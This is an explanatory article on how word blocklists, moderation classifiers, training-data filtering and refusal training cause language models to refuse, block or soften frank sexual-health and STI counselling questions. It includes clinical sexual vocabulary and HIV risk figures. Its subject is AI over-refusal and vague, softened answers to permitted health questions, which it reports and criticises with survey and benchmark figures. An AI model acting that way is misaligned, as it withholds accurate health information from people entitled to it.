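# Language Models in Sexual-Health and STI Counselling: How Filtering Sexual Words Affects Their Usefulness

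## Sexual-health counselling and the words it needs

In sexual-health counselling, a clinician or trained adviser works out which infections a person may have been exposed to, what to test for and when, and how the person can avoid catching or passing on infections. Much of it concerns sexually transmitted infections (STIs), such as chlamydia, gonorrhoea, syphilis, herpes and HIV. It is part of sexual and reproductive health, which also covers contraception, pregnancy, abortion and sexual function. People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT many of the same questions. The companies behind these chatbots try to stop them from producing pornography or helping with sexual abuse, but such content uses many of the same words as sexual-health advice. A filter that relies largely on words may therefore block a frank question about anal sex and HIV.

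In *Sexually transmitted infections*, the World Health Organization (WHO) lists what a patient with an STI should receive. The list includes a medical and sexual history, diagnosis, effective treatment, counselling about the infection and its risks, and advice on taking the medicine properly. It also includes condoms, vaccines, services for sexual partners, follow-up and PrEP, medicine taken before possible exposure to prevent HIV. WHO's 2026 consolidated STI handbook covers the same range, from prevention to the management of partners. A chatbot cannot take a swab or hand over antibiotics, but much of the remaining care consists of conversation.

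### What a counsellor asks, and why

The history comes first because the later steps depend on it. In CDC's *Guide to Taking a Sexual History*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sorts the questions under five Ps:

- Partners: how many, of which genders, and whether they have other partners.
- Practices: oral, vaginal or anal sex, which parts of the body touch, and whether drugs or payment play a part.
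- Protection: condoms and other barriers, how often and in which situations the patient goes without them, vaccines, and PrEP.
- Past history: earlier tests, diagnoses and treatment, and partners' infections, including their HIV status.
- Pregnancy intention: whether and when the patient wants children, and what contraception they use.

CDC adds that the aim is better health, and that clinicians should not press for full disclosure for its own sake.

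British guidance is more explicit about what each answer is for. The *2019 UK National Guideline for consultations requiring sexual history taking* (Brook, Church and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason beside most of its questions. The date of the last sexual contact shows whether the patient is still in a window period, the time after exposure when a test cannot yet detect an infection. It also shows whether there is still time for emergency contraception or for PEP, a course of HIV medicine that a person must start within 72 hours of exposure. Clinicians ask about the type of relationship and whether the patient can still reach the partner in case that partner needs to be told about an infection. They ask about the past three months because a negative syphilis test on the day, or a negative result from an older type of HIV test, does not rule out an infection from that period.

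Clinicians ask about sexual practices to decide which parts of the body to sample. Most recommendations in the British guideline are graded D for evidence because they rest on what clinicians regard as good practice, but the recommendation to ask about the type of sexual contact is graded A.

*Men Who Have Sex with Men (MSM)*, a chapter of CDC's *Sexually Transmitted Infections Treatment Guidelines, 2021*, which the agency still presented as its guidance in 2026, matches tests to the kinds of sex a man has had. A man who has had insertive intercourse in the past year needs a urine test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia. Receptive anal intercourse calls for a rectal swab, and receptive oral intercourse for a throat swab for gonorrhoea, whether or not he used condoms. If a clinic tests only the urethra or urine of men who have sex with men, it may miss about 70% of their gonorrhoea and chlamydia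 infections, because most infections of the throat and rectum cause no symptoms. A man who has told a clinic only that he "had sex" could give a urine sample and test negative despite having an infection in his throat or rectum.

HIV risk varies even more with the act. In *About the Data*, the notes to its online risk calculator, CDC estimates the number of infections per 10,000 acts without condoms or PrEP, with a partner who has HIV and whose treatment is not suppressing the virus. The estimates are about 138 for receptive anal sex, 11 for insertive anal sex, 8 for receptive vaginal sex and 4 for insertive vaginal sex. For oral sex, the risk is extremely low to none. "Unprotected sex" could therefore mean a risk of 4 or of 138 per 10,000 acts. Condoms reduce the receptive anal figure to about 39, which is still nearly five times the figure for receptive vaginal sex without a condom. Consistent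 PrEP reduces it to about 1, and it falls to zero if the partner's treatment keeps the virus undetectable.

Suppose a man writes, "I bottomed last night and the condom broke." A counsellor who knows the word "bottomed" learns that he was the receptive partner in anal sex, the act with the highest HIV risk. He has perhaps two days left to start PEP. A test this morning would not detect an infection from last night. When he tests for gonorrhoea and chlamydia, he will need a rectal swab. The counsellor still has to ask about the other man's HIV status and about oral sex.

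If he later tests positive, the conversation turns to telling his partners. WHO's *Updated recommendations for the treatment of Neisseria gonorrhoeae, Chlamydia trachomatis* (2024) strongly recommends offering help with this, on low-certainty evidence, and insists that it stay voluntary. The partner will also need to know what kind of contact they had, for the same reasons.

Clinics can work around a vague sexual history by testing every likely site of infection. The CDC acknowledges that screening based on history alone may work poorly, because clinicians and patients find the questions uncomfortable and some men who report no throat or rectal exposure have infections there. It therefore allows clinics to offer throat and rectal swabs to men who have not reported exposure at those sites. A chatbot, by contrast, can only tell users which tests to ask for, and it has only the words they type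 to go on.

### Four ways of naming the same thing

Those words come in several registers. Clinical terms appear in laboratory forms and guidelines. Plain terms name the body parts and what they do. Slang is everyday speech and often crude. Community terms developed within particular groups, such as gay men or transgender people, and may feel most natural to a patient.

| Clinical | Plain | Slang | Community |
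|---|---|---|---|
| fellatio | mouth on penis | blowjob | – |
| receptive anal intercourse | having a partner's penis in your anus | butt sex | bottoming |
| insertive anal intercourse | putting your penis in a partner's anus | butt sex | topping |
| oral-anal contact | mouth on anus | eating ass | rimming |
| vaginal intercourse | penis in vagina | – | front-hole sex |
| condomless intercourse | sex without a condom | going raw | barebacking |
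| gonorrhoea | – | the clap | – |

Health workers and writers regularly mix clinical and colloquial terms. CDC's sample questions use the phrase "penis in the anus" but also ask whether the patient is "a top and/or bottom". The Florida Department of Health prints "bottom" next to the clinical phrase in a chart matching practices to swabs, and the NYC Health Department's version of the five Ps offers "front hole" as an alternative to "vaginal". Trenton Straube, writing about HIV risk in the magazine *POZ*, uses "blowjob" and "fellatio" within a few lines of each other.

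Polite wording is sometimes less exact than slang. "Bottoming" means being the receptive partner, a detail that "anal sex" leaves out. According to CDC figures, the receptive partner's HIV risk is more than twelve times the insertive partner's.

Brook and colleagues advise clinicians to consider using sexually explicit language if it is clear and both they and the patient are comfortable with it. The health-information site Patient.info says a clinician must understand the patient's slang and make sure the patient understands the medical terms. Some patients like a doctor to use colloquial language, while others find it off-putting. In *Understanding access to sexual and reproductive health in general practice*, a review of earlier studies, one general practitioner described patients using different terms to explain their sexual activities.

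Official documents also use explicit words. CDC's chapter on men who have sex with men includes "rimming", "fisting" and "chem sex" (sex on drugs such as crystal methamphetamine), because these practices affect how infections spread. If any of these terms were on a blocklist, a list of words that makes a system block any text containing them, the system would block CDC's own guideline.

### Where a chatbot's answer can fail

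In a November 2025 Censuswide survey of 2,003 people in the UK aged 16 and over, 38% said they had used AI for sexual-health advice. Among those aged 25 to 34, the share was 65%. The figures come from *The risky rise of AI medical advice* by Asda Online Doctor, which paid for the survey. The company runs an online doctor service, so it has a commercial interest in the article's message that people should see a doctor instead. The 38% figure also covers sexual health in general and does not show how many people asked about STIs. Of those who had used AI this way, 22% said they were too embarrassed to talk to friends or family, and 18% said they were too embarrassed to talk to a doctor. *Asking AI About Sex and Relationships*, a guide for parents and professionals from the UK sexual-health charity Brook, also says AI appeals to young people because it feels private and less embarrassing.

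These chatbots run on language models, programs that write a reply piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. A model learns what is likely from a very large body of text, in which medical pages and crude forum posts may use the same words. Developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its replies, so that it answers questions helpfully and declines certain requests. A general-purpose model is one that its maker offers for all kinds of tasks, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is such a model with other software around it. A clinic, charity or company can also build a service on someone else's model. This deployer usually writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything.

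An answer to the man with the broken condom could go wrong in any of these places:

1. A content filter, a separate program that scores messages, can stop his question before the model receives it. Since the question is harmless, this would be a false positive.
2. The model itself can decline to answer, which is a refusal. When the request is harmless and the rules permit it, the term is over-refusal.
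3. A content filter can stop the reply after the model has written it. A good reply here has to mention the rectum, semen and condoms, so it may contain more sexual vocabulary than the question did.
4. A company rule can put the subject out of bounds. A retailer's shopping assistant, for example, might have a system prompt that excludes all sexual topics, and the model would then be working as its deployer intended.
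5. An age rule can narrow the answer if the user is under 18, or if the company estimates from the account and behaviour that he is (age prediction).
6. The model can reply with a softened answer, one that leaves out or blurs the sexual detail he needs. "Consider getting tested and speak to a healthcare provider" is true, but it omits both the 72-hour limit and the rectal swab.

A softened answer is harder for users to notice than a refusal because it looks complete to anyone who does not already know what is missing.

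Even when a chatbot's answer is visibly blocked, an outsider often cannot tell which layer of the system blocked it. Asda Online Doctor's staff posed as a 13-year-old and asked three chatbots whether it was all right to have sex with "my girlfriend", then asked the same about "my boyfriend". Google's Gemini 3 answered the question about a girlfriend but returned only the notice "Content blocked" for the one about a boyfriend. The notice's wording suggests a filter, but an age rule could have played a part. Each question was tried only once, so the difference may also have been chance.

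### The complaint that models censor this vocabulary

Within months of ChatGPT's release, doctors worried that its content filter might flag legitimate medical questions. Egli (2023), in *ChatGPT, GPT-4, and Other Large Language Models*, an opinion article in *Clinical Infectious Diseases*, discussed what chatbots might do for the microbiology laboratory. Under the heading "Restricted Output", Egli wrote that OpenAI used a filter, its Moderation API, to flag violence, self-harm, hate and sexual content, and that this restricted the chatbot's output too much. Egli suggested only that a request for information about sexually transmitted diseases or the side effects of drugs "might be wrongly flagged" if the user's context and intention were unclear, and did not test such questions on the filter. Egli also objected to OpenAI's reliance on its trainers' subjective opinions about what is inappropriate,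 but did not separate the effects of the filter from those of the model's training.

The complaint appeared again in December 2024, in a paper about Otiz, a chatbot built for STI counselling. *Performance of a large language model-Artificial Intelligence-based chatbot for counseling patients* (Mehta, Ambepitiya and colleagues, 2024) says that current models "might censor some words or not accept them as inputs". Rejecting a word as input would point to a filter on the question, while censoring words could mean almost any of the later failures. The paper gives no reference, example or test for the claim. The claim is part of its case for building Otiz, and four of the five authors worked for HeHealth, the company behind the chatbot. Otiz itself runs on GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Specialists who tried it listed its main weaknesses, such as repetition and slow replies, and did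 not include blocked words.

Neither paper shows how often chatbots block sexual-health questions, though both describe something that could plausibly happen. Newer models have also replaced the ones they discuss. In July 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, asked three recent models 30 STI questions, twice each, and two specialists rated all 180 replies. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 both had a median accuracy of 5 out of 5. The questions were polite and grammatical, such as "Can I get an STI from oral sex, and how do I protect myself?" None used slang or the word "anal".

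## Filters that check messages before and after the model

Egli's 2023 complaint was about a content filter. Companies add these filters because training does not make a model fully reliable, and a persistent user can sometimes get it to write things its developer meant to prevent. For sexual content, the main targets are pornography, prostitution, sexual abuse and the grooming of children, all of which Microsoft names in its definition of the sexual category. The same filters usually also check for hate, violence and self-harm.

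A filter can check the user's message or the model's reply. It may compare the text with a list of words or use a classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into categories.

### Blocklists

A blocklist filter matches strings of characters. If it searches for them anywhere in a text, it will find "tit" in "hepatitis", "cum" in "circumcision" and "anal" in "analgesic". Programmers can avoid these errors by matching only whole words, but the filter will still block "anal swab" and "anal cancer", because "anal" is the correct medical word and the filter ignores the surrounding sentence.

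Blocklists also miss a lot, because someone looking for pornography can write "an4l" or use a euphemism. A list that contains "anal" would block a message with the clinical term "receptive anal intercourse" but let through "I bottomed last night and the condom broke".

Word lists hinder even people writing about child protection. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*, a page for developers about child sexual abuse material, has a comment in its source text that turns off an automatic profanity check because the guide "necessarily discusses sexual abuse". That check is for writers and doesn't filter chatbot messages, but a leaflet on anal sex and HIV could trigger it for the same reason.

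The advantage of a blocklist is that anyone who can read it can work out why it stopped a message. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* explains that customers can apply their own lists, or a built-in profanity list, to the input, the output or both. Developers have also used blocklists to remove pages from training data, which changes what a model learns.

### Classifiers and thresholds

A classifier learns from labelled examples and can take context into account, so it may treat a question about an anal swab very differently from a pornographic story that uses the word "anal". OpenAI's moderation service, the current version of the filter Egli wrote about, scores each text in 13 categories, two of which are sexual. OpenAI defines the score as the classifier's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the text belongs in the category. A high score therefore does not mean that the text is extreme,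 and a mild but unmistakably erotic sentence could score higher than an ambiguous sentence about abuse.

Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score at which the software acts. Lowering it catches more prohibited text but also more harmless text. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". If a developer requests scores together with a reply, the model writes the reply as usual, and the developer's software decides whether to show it. Two clinics using the same classifier could therefore treat the same message differently. OpenAI also warns that a reply declining a harmful request can be flagged if it discusses the harm. Developers may also have to readjust their thresholds when the company upgrades the classifier, according to OpenAI.

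OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a score for the classifier in each of 13 categories. The score combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are prohibited, with recall, the share of prohibited texts that are flagged, across all possible thresholds. A perfect classifier would score 1. The sexual category scored 0.950, the highest of the 13. OpenAI ran the tests in September 2024 on public collections of text and gives no separate figure for health questions. The score also depends on how common prohibited text is in the test collection, so a clinic, where such text is presumably rare, cannot use it to determine its own error rate.

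### Microsoft's filter

A clinic that wants to build a chatbot on OpenAI's models can rent them through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. As Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes, the platform runs both the user's prompt and the model's reply through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Instead of a score between 0 and 1, the customer gets one of four severity levels per category. For sexual text, Microsoft defines them roughly as follows:

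| Level | What it covers | At the default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Sexual terms in medicine, education, science and similar contexts | Passes |
| Low | Medical prescriptions and diagnosis; personal experiences and sexual problems, with some graphic content | Passes |
| Medium | Arousal and sexual activity in explicit, graphic terms; mentions of masturbation; advertisements for sex toys | Blocked |
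| High | Detailed descriptions of sexual activity; rape and abuse; solicitation; any reference to underage sex | Blocked |

The default threshold is medium, and Microsoft applies it to prompts and replies alike.

As written, these definitions should allow a lot of clinical discussion, because they rate medical content as safe and a patient's account of a sexual problem as low. But some ordinary counselling could be rated higher. A man who says he has pain when he masturbates is describing a sexual problem (low) and mentioning masturbation (medium). "Detailed descriptions of sexual activity" are rated high, yet a clinician may need a detailed sexual history to decide which swabs to take. The high level also includes any "potential reference to underage sex", which could cover a 15-year-old asking for a chlamydia test.

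If the filter blocks a prompt, the model never produces an answer, and the clinic's software receives an HTTP 400 (bad request) error labelled "content_filter". The error also indicates which category triggered the block. If the filter blocks a reply, the software usually gets no text, only "content_filter" as the reason the reply ended. Many chatbots show a reply while the model is still writing it, so the patient may already have read the beginning when the filter cuts off the rest.

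When the filter blocks a message, the clinic's developers decide what the patient sees. Microsoft advises developers to plan for this case. They could show a telephone number and an explanation, but if they overlook it, the patient may see a blank screen. Developers also have to plan for the filter being down or too slow. The request then goes through unfiltered, and the data that accompanies the reply includes an error note.

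Any customer can change the thresholds, separately for prompts and replies. A sexual-health service could set the sexual category to high, so that the filter blocks only the most severe level, and leave the other categories unchanged. It could also use different settings for individual requests. However, Microsoft's current overview of these controls has the labels reversed. It calls the low setting "least restrictive" and the high setting "most restrictive", although by its own description the low setting flags everything from low severity upwards. The configuration guide correctly calls low the strictest setting. A developer who trusted the labels and chose "low" to relax the filter would start blocking patients' accounts of their sexual problems.

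Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off or to have it annotate messages without blocking them. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible programme. According to the configuration guide, it is currently not possible to become a managed customer.

In *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Bell (2026) described a startup that handles sensitive data and had set its filter to block only high-risk content. The filter still blocked a prompt that Bell considered harmless, and blocked it again after the company removed anything that might be misread. Microsoft then rejected the startup's application for modified filtering, citing "Unmanaged". This is one customer's account, and Bell did not name the content category involved. But under the published rules, a small sexual-health charity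 without a Microsoft account team would also be turned down.

### The broken condom, check by check

If a patient writes "the condom broke during anal sex last night" to a clinic's chatbot, a blocklist that contains "anal", "sex" or "condom" will stop the message before it reaches the model.

If the message passes, the classifier rates it. Under Microsoft's definitions, the rating should be safe if the message counts as a medical matter, or low if it counts as a personal experience of a sexual problem. Both ratings pass at the default setting, and only the strictest setting would block a low rating. However, the classifier can misapply these definitions, for example by rating the message medium because it mentions a sexual act.

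The patient's next message may be harder to classify. A counsellor would want to know whether the partner ejaculated, and the patient might answer, "Yes, he came inside me." This is useful clinical information, but on its own it resembles Microsoft's example of medium severity, "We both climaxed at the same time." An older version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation states that the system looks for sexual content in the latest user message. If it still works this way, the system may rate the answer without considering the clinical question that would explain it or a system prompt introducing the chatbot as a sexual-health service.

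Then the filter checks the reply. A good reply would ask whether the patient was the receptive partner, explain that HIV can pass through the lining of the rectum, and urge him to seek PEP within 72 hours of the exposure. This is all medical information, so the filter should allow it. If the classifier wrongly blocks the reply while the chatbot is streaming it, the patient might see two sympathetic sentences but not the one about the deadline.

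### How other definitions treat health

OpenAI's sexual category covers content "meant to arouse sexual excitement" or that promotes sexual services, and explicitly excludes sex education and wellness. By that wording, the message about the broken condom is outside the category. OpenAI has a separate category for sexual content involving anyone under 18. Its definition does not repeat the exclusion, though "sexual content" could reasonably be read to mean the same in both places. Because a classifier learns from examples, a 16-year-old's message about anal sex and a broken condom is closer to the prohibited examples than an adult's would be.

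Llama Guard is a language model from Meta that classifies conversations as "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the codes of any categories violated. Developers can download it and run it themselves. When it assesses a reply, it also receives the user's message for context. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* defines category S12, sexual content, as depictions of nude adults, erotic descriptions and explicit depictions of sex acts. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, shortens this to responses that contain erotica. Neither definition mentions health, but health advice, such as what to do about HIV after a condom breaks, is not erotica.

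Llama Guard could still flag the same advice under category S6, which covers "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice". Telling a patient to start PEP within 72 hours is medical advice. A developer who looked only at the sexual category would not find the cause. Llama Guard receives its list of categories as part of its instructions, so a clinic can leave out S6 or rewrite it to permit sexual-health advice.

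*SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in explicitly allowing health information. It is a framework for testing models, in which one model plays a user trying to get harmful answers and another judges the replies against a written policy. Its policy on sexual harm comes with an "Adult Information Policy" that allows information about contraception and sexually transmitted infections, advice on sexual relationships, and discussion of the benefits of masturbation. The researchers work at Microsoft, whose commercial filter rates mentions of masturbation as medium severity and blocks them by default.

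Even this policy contradicts itself. Its section on harm lists sexual language in contexts that are not arousing, with the example "Discussing sexual health in an educational setting." This entry is probably meant as an exception, but it appears in a list introduced as examples of language that may be harmful. A model judging replies by this text would therefore be given sexual-health education as an example of both acceptable and potentially harmful language.

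The table applies each written definition to two subjects. The classifiers themselves may decide differently.

| System | Information about STIs and contraception | A factual question about masturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Safe | Medium, so blocked by default |
| OpenAI | Excluded from the sexual category | Excluded, if it counts as sex education or wellness |
| Meta | Outside S12, but advice may fall under S6 | Outside S12 |
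| Jindal and colleagues | Acceptable | Acceptable |

### Why most blocks at a clinic could be wrong

Even an accurate filter can be wrong about most of the messages it flags if prohibited messages are rare. In a hypothetical example, a clinic's chatbot receives 100,000 messages, of which 500 are prohibited. A filter that catches 90% of the prohibited messages and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones would flag 450 prohibited messages and 2,985 harmless ones.

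- Prohibited messages blocked: 90% of 500 = 450. The other 50 get through.
- Harmless messages blocked: 3% of 99,500 = 2,985.
- Share of blocks that are right: 450 ÷ (450 + 2,985) = about 13%.

About seven of every eight blocked messages would come from people with a legitimate question. If the same filter worked on a public chatbot where 5% of messages were prohibited, it would block 4,500 prohibited and 2,850 harmless messages, so about 61% of its blocks would be correct. That share would be higher because more of the messages were prohibited, even though the filter was no more accurate. A company that has tested its filter on general traffic may therefore rate it much more highly than a clinic should.

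For a patient, the whole conversation matters. If each harmless message has a 3% chance of being wrongly blocked, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong block in ten messages is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If the filter also checks the chatbot's ten replies and makes mistakes at the same rate, the chance rises to about 46%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a filter that wrongly blocks one message about anal sex is likely to block the next. Suppose that a tenth of the clinic's harmless messages are about anal sex and that all 2,985 wrong blocks fall on them. The filter would then stop 30% of those messages and none of the other harmless ones. Someone who sent ten messages about anal sex would have a 97% chance of at least one wrong block, if errors within the topic were independent. The overall error rate would still be 3%, and most patients would never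 notice the filter.

Tests in other fields show that some requests are blocked again when they are resent. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, a cybersecurity filter stopped 15 of 300 routine items sent to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Another 11 replies broke off early for unknown reasons. When the researchers resent 23 of the affected items, 14 met the same block, 8 broke off again and 1 got an answer. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that a filter run by the Chinese company Moonshot blocked the same collection of encyclopedia text ten times in a row, after letting the identical request through twice.

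Other filters are less consistent. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions from clinical records, reports that a filter blocked replies in 11 cases, but trying again usually worked. In eight other cases, all involving sensitive clinical content, the model itself refused, and those refusals persisted. Resending a question may therefore help a patient when a filter blocked the reply, but not when the model refused.

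### Reports of blocked health text

Developers of health services have complained about these filters on Microsoft's support forum. Rota (2026), in *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction*, described a voicebot that answers questions about vaccination from official sources. The bot could answer "Are vaccines safe?", but "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" produced error 400 before the model could correct the claim. Rota reported the same behaviour in several healthcare bots. The post does not show which filter category caused the error. A volunteer on the forum suggested that the filter treats such phrases as medical misinformation, but Microsoft's published categories do not include one for that. The volunteer also suggested rewriting users' questions in neutral language before sending them to Azure, but in sexual health this could remove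 the detail that determines the advice.

Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, reports a similar problem with software that transcribes psychologists' and psychiatrists' notes. The filter blocked phrases such as "no self-injury intentions", which clinicians write to record that a danger is absent. This happened even though the developers had relaxed the settings as far as they could and requested an exemption. Microsoft defines medical text about self-harm as safe and a personal experience of it as low severity, so the filter should have let such notes through. If Müller's account is right, the definitions are a poor guide to how the filter treats clinical shorthand.

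Only *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* (Pierre-Yves, 2025) reported a mistake in the sexual category. The filter gave the label "Sexual (medium)" to a French instruction that told a chatbot to ask whether the user preferred the formal or the informal word for "you". Pierre-Yves also found that wrong blocks were much more frequent in French than in English. Microsoft trained and tested the classifiers on eight languages, including French, and warns that quality may vary in others. A clinic serving patients in Polish or Arabic would have to run its own tests.

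These reports come from individual users, and nobody else appears to have checked them. People have little reason to post on a support forum when a filter works, so the posts do not show how often it fails.

A few research teams have counted how often filters block clinical text. For *MedAlign* (2023), clinicians wrote 303 questions and instructions about patients' health records, and the researchers sent them with the records to GPT-4 through Azure. The filter prevented at least one version of the setup from answering 44 of them, almost 15%. The researchers suspected that descriptions of anatomy were triggering it. In their example, a sentence about a baby who had trouble breastfeeding, "she pushes out the nipple with her tongue", triggered the filter by itself.

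*Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* reports a much lower rate. Azure's filter left three of 200 notes from emergency departments (1.5%) without a usable answer. Text length may explain some of the difference, since a whole health record gives a filter many more chances to find something objectionable than a single note does. The encyclopedia test supports this explanation because Moonshot's filter rejected collections of 512 and 1,024 articles but let smaller ones pass. MedAlign's researchers also tried splitting each record into pieces, so that the model could still answer from the rest if the filter blocked one.

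A patient's message is shorter than any of these texts, which should make it less likely to trigger the filters, but a larger part of it may be about sex, so neither 15% nor 1.5% is a sensible estimate for a sexual-health chatbot. Both figures also come from studies of GPT-4, and Microsoft may have changed its classifiers since.

Hospitals can sometimes keep filters from blocking clinical prompts by changing the filter settings. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, the default filter blocked prompts because it classified some of their language as violent. The team installed a custom configuration to prevent this.

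A count of blank replies can mislead because either a filter or a length limit may have caused them. In *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what models leave out of clinical advice, 86 of GPT-5.2's 600 replies were blank. These included 73 of the 220 replies to questions framed as coming from a physician, and none of the 220 replies to the matching questions from laypeople. A filter reacting to professional language could explain the difference. However, all but one of the blank replies had used up the maximum length the researchers allowed, so the model may have run out of room before it produced visible text. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right because they had not recorded the code that gives the reason a reply ended.

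*Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* is much closer to the subject but leaves the same uncertainty. It tested three chatbots on real questions from callers to a sexual-health clinic. One chatbot, which ran on Azure, could not answer some of the questions "due to its restricted configuration", so one analysis compared the chatbots only on the remaining 168. The restriction may have been a content filter, but it could equally have been an instruction to answer only from approved documents.

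## How training makes a model avoid sexual words

A chatbot with no content filter can still refuse a question about anal sex because of how its developer trained it. The developer may have removed pages with sexual words from the model's initial training text, and some of the example replies used later in training are refusals. Removing pages can leave gaps in what the model knows, while training on refusals can make it decline questions it could have answered well.

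### Pages removed from the training text

The effect of a word list on training text is easiest to see in C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, because researchers have audited it. Its makers took a copy of the public web from April 2019 and removed text that did not look like natural English. They also removed every page containing any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which includes "sex". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions, where leaving out "sex" does little harm. Because C4's makers applied it to whole pages, they also removed pages that used the word in advice on safer sex. Developers used C4 to train T5 and the Switch Transformer, which in 2021 were two of the largest English language models.

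Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the word-list filter. The filter had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 21%. The deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed, so a thorough medical guide is at greater risk than a short advertisement.

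The researchers drew 100,000 of the deleted pages at random and used software to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. The filter was meant to remove obscenity, but it also removed a good deal of medical text. Some of the remaining 69% may still be harmful, because the list also contains slurs and a group's general subject does not show how each page used the listed word.

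The word list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a sample of 50 deleted pages, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about marriage or dating. The researchers also used a statistical model, built from tweets, to estimate which variety of English each page was in. The word list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

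Ordinary health advice that uses the word "bottoming" probably appears mainly on pages by and for gay men, so a model trained on C4 may have seen the word less often in that setting. Dodge and colleagues expected such models to do worse on text from and about minorities but did not test this. They recommended that developers stop using blocklists to build web text datasets.

Other developers have chosen pages differently. According to Dodge and colleagues, OpenAI built GPT-3's web data by keeping pages that resembled documents in other collections and removing duplicates. The makers of OSCAR, another web collection, judged pages by their address. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes how they started from a list of about 3.7 million adult sites and pages, the kind of list schools use to control internet access. Such a list doesn't catch a clinic's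 page on anal sex, whatever words the page contains. But it also covers several social networks, because their users may post adult material, so it could catch ordinary conversations about sexual health.

More recent research uses classifiers. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), a classifier rated each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). The researchers treated documents rated 3 or higher as harmful, and these made up 5.5% of their 500 billion tokens. The scale covers harm in general, and they give no separate figure for sexual text. One model learned nothing from the harmful documents. For others, the researchers kept these documents and inserted short comments that judged the content by a written set of values. The models trained with comments resisted manipulation better than the filtered one, generally without refusing more harmless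 requests. All the models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), but the result suggests that developers can teach a model caution about a text without deleting it.

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot repeat the C4 audit on it. Their models clearly did learn about STIs, since GPT-5.4 accurately answered Zhang and colleagues' politely worded STI questions in 2026. Missing knowledge is therefore an unlikely reason for a current model to decline such a question, except perhaps when the question depends on slang.

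### How a model learns to refuse

A model trained only on web text continues whatever text it receives. If a user asks how to build a bomb, it may write instructions or add a second question, as a forum post might. Developers therefore train it on example requests with suitable replies until it gives such replies a high probability. Most examples show a helpful answer. Safety tuning adds harmful requests paired with refusals, typically an apology such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" followed by a reason.

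In a further step, people compare several replies to the same request, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Another model can also compare the replies, using written rules. Egli's objection to the subjective opinions of OpenAI's trainers is about this kind of judgment. Suppose a rater is comparing two replies to a question about anal sex and HIV. One explains how the virus passes through the lining of the rectum, and the other suggests seeing a doctor. If the rater's instructions warn against sexual content but do not mention needless caution, the rater will tend to choose the vaguer reply. After training on many such choices, the model will routinely produce softened answers.

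Nothing in these examples marks which part of a request made it harmful. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, describe a request *x* as carrying two signals:

φ(x) = φ_sem(x) + φ_surf(x)

The first term represents what the person wants, and the second represents the wording. Kim and Kim offer this as a way of thinking about the problem, without assuming that a model stores the two separately. In a request for pornography that contains the word "anal", both terms favour refusal. In a question about an anal swab, the wording still favours refusal, but what the person wants favours an answer. A model can learn to respond to what the person wants only if its training includes enough cases in which the two conflict.

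A few such cases are not enough. Suppose, for example, that 50 training requests contain the word "anal". Of these, 48 ask for pornography and get a refusal, and two ask about health and get an answer.

- The crude rule "refuse whenever the word appears" fits 48 of the 50 examples, or 96%.
- If the developer adds another 46 health questions with answers, the same rule fits only 48 of 96 examples, or 50%.

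Training changes a model where its replies differ from the examples. If refusing every message that contains a sexual word matches 96% of the examples with that word, training has little left to correct, and the model can rely on the word alone. If refusing matches only 50%, the model has to use the rest of the sentence. Refusing based on the word alone would work worst at a sexual-health clinic, where nearly every message containing the word is a health question.

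### How researchers measure over-refusal

Two collections of test prompts, XSTest and OR-Bench, have become the usual measures. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts, written by hand, and 200 harmful ones for contrast (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025, *No for Some, Yes for Others*). A typical harmless prompt uses an alarming word in an innocent sense. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on checking text against written policies, gives the example of "kill a process", which means stopping a computer program. A model that refuses both the harmless prompt and its harmful counterpart is probably reacting to the word, and a model that answers both is unsafe.

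A pair of safe and unsafe prompts on sexual health might be "How can I make anal sex less painful?" and "How can I pressure my girlfriend into anal sex?" But XSTest mostly sorts its prompts by what might cause a model to misunderstand them, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech and historical events. A good score on it is weak evidence of how well a model responds to a patient who uses a sexual word in its sexual sense.

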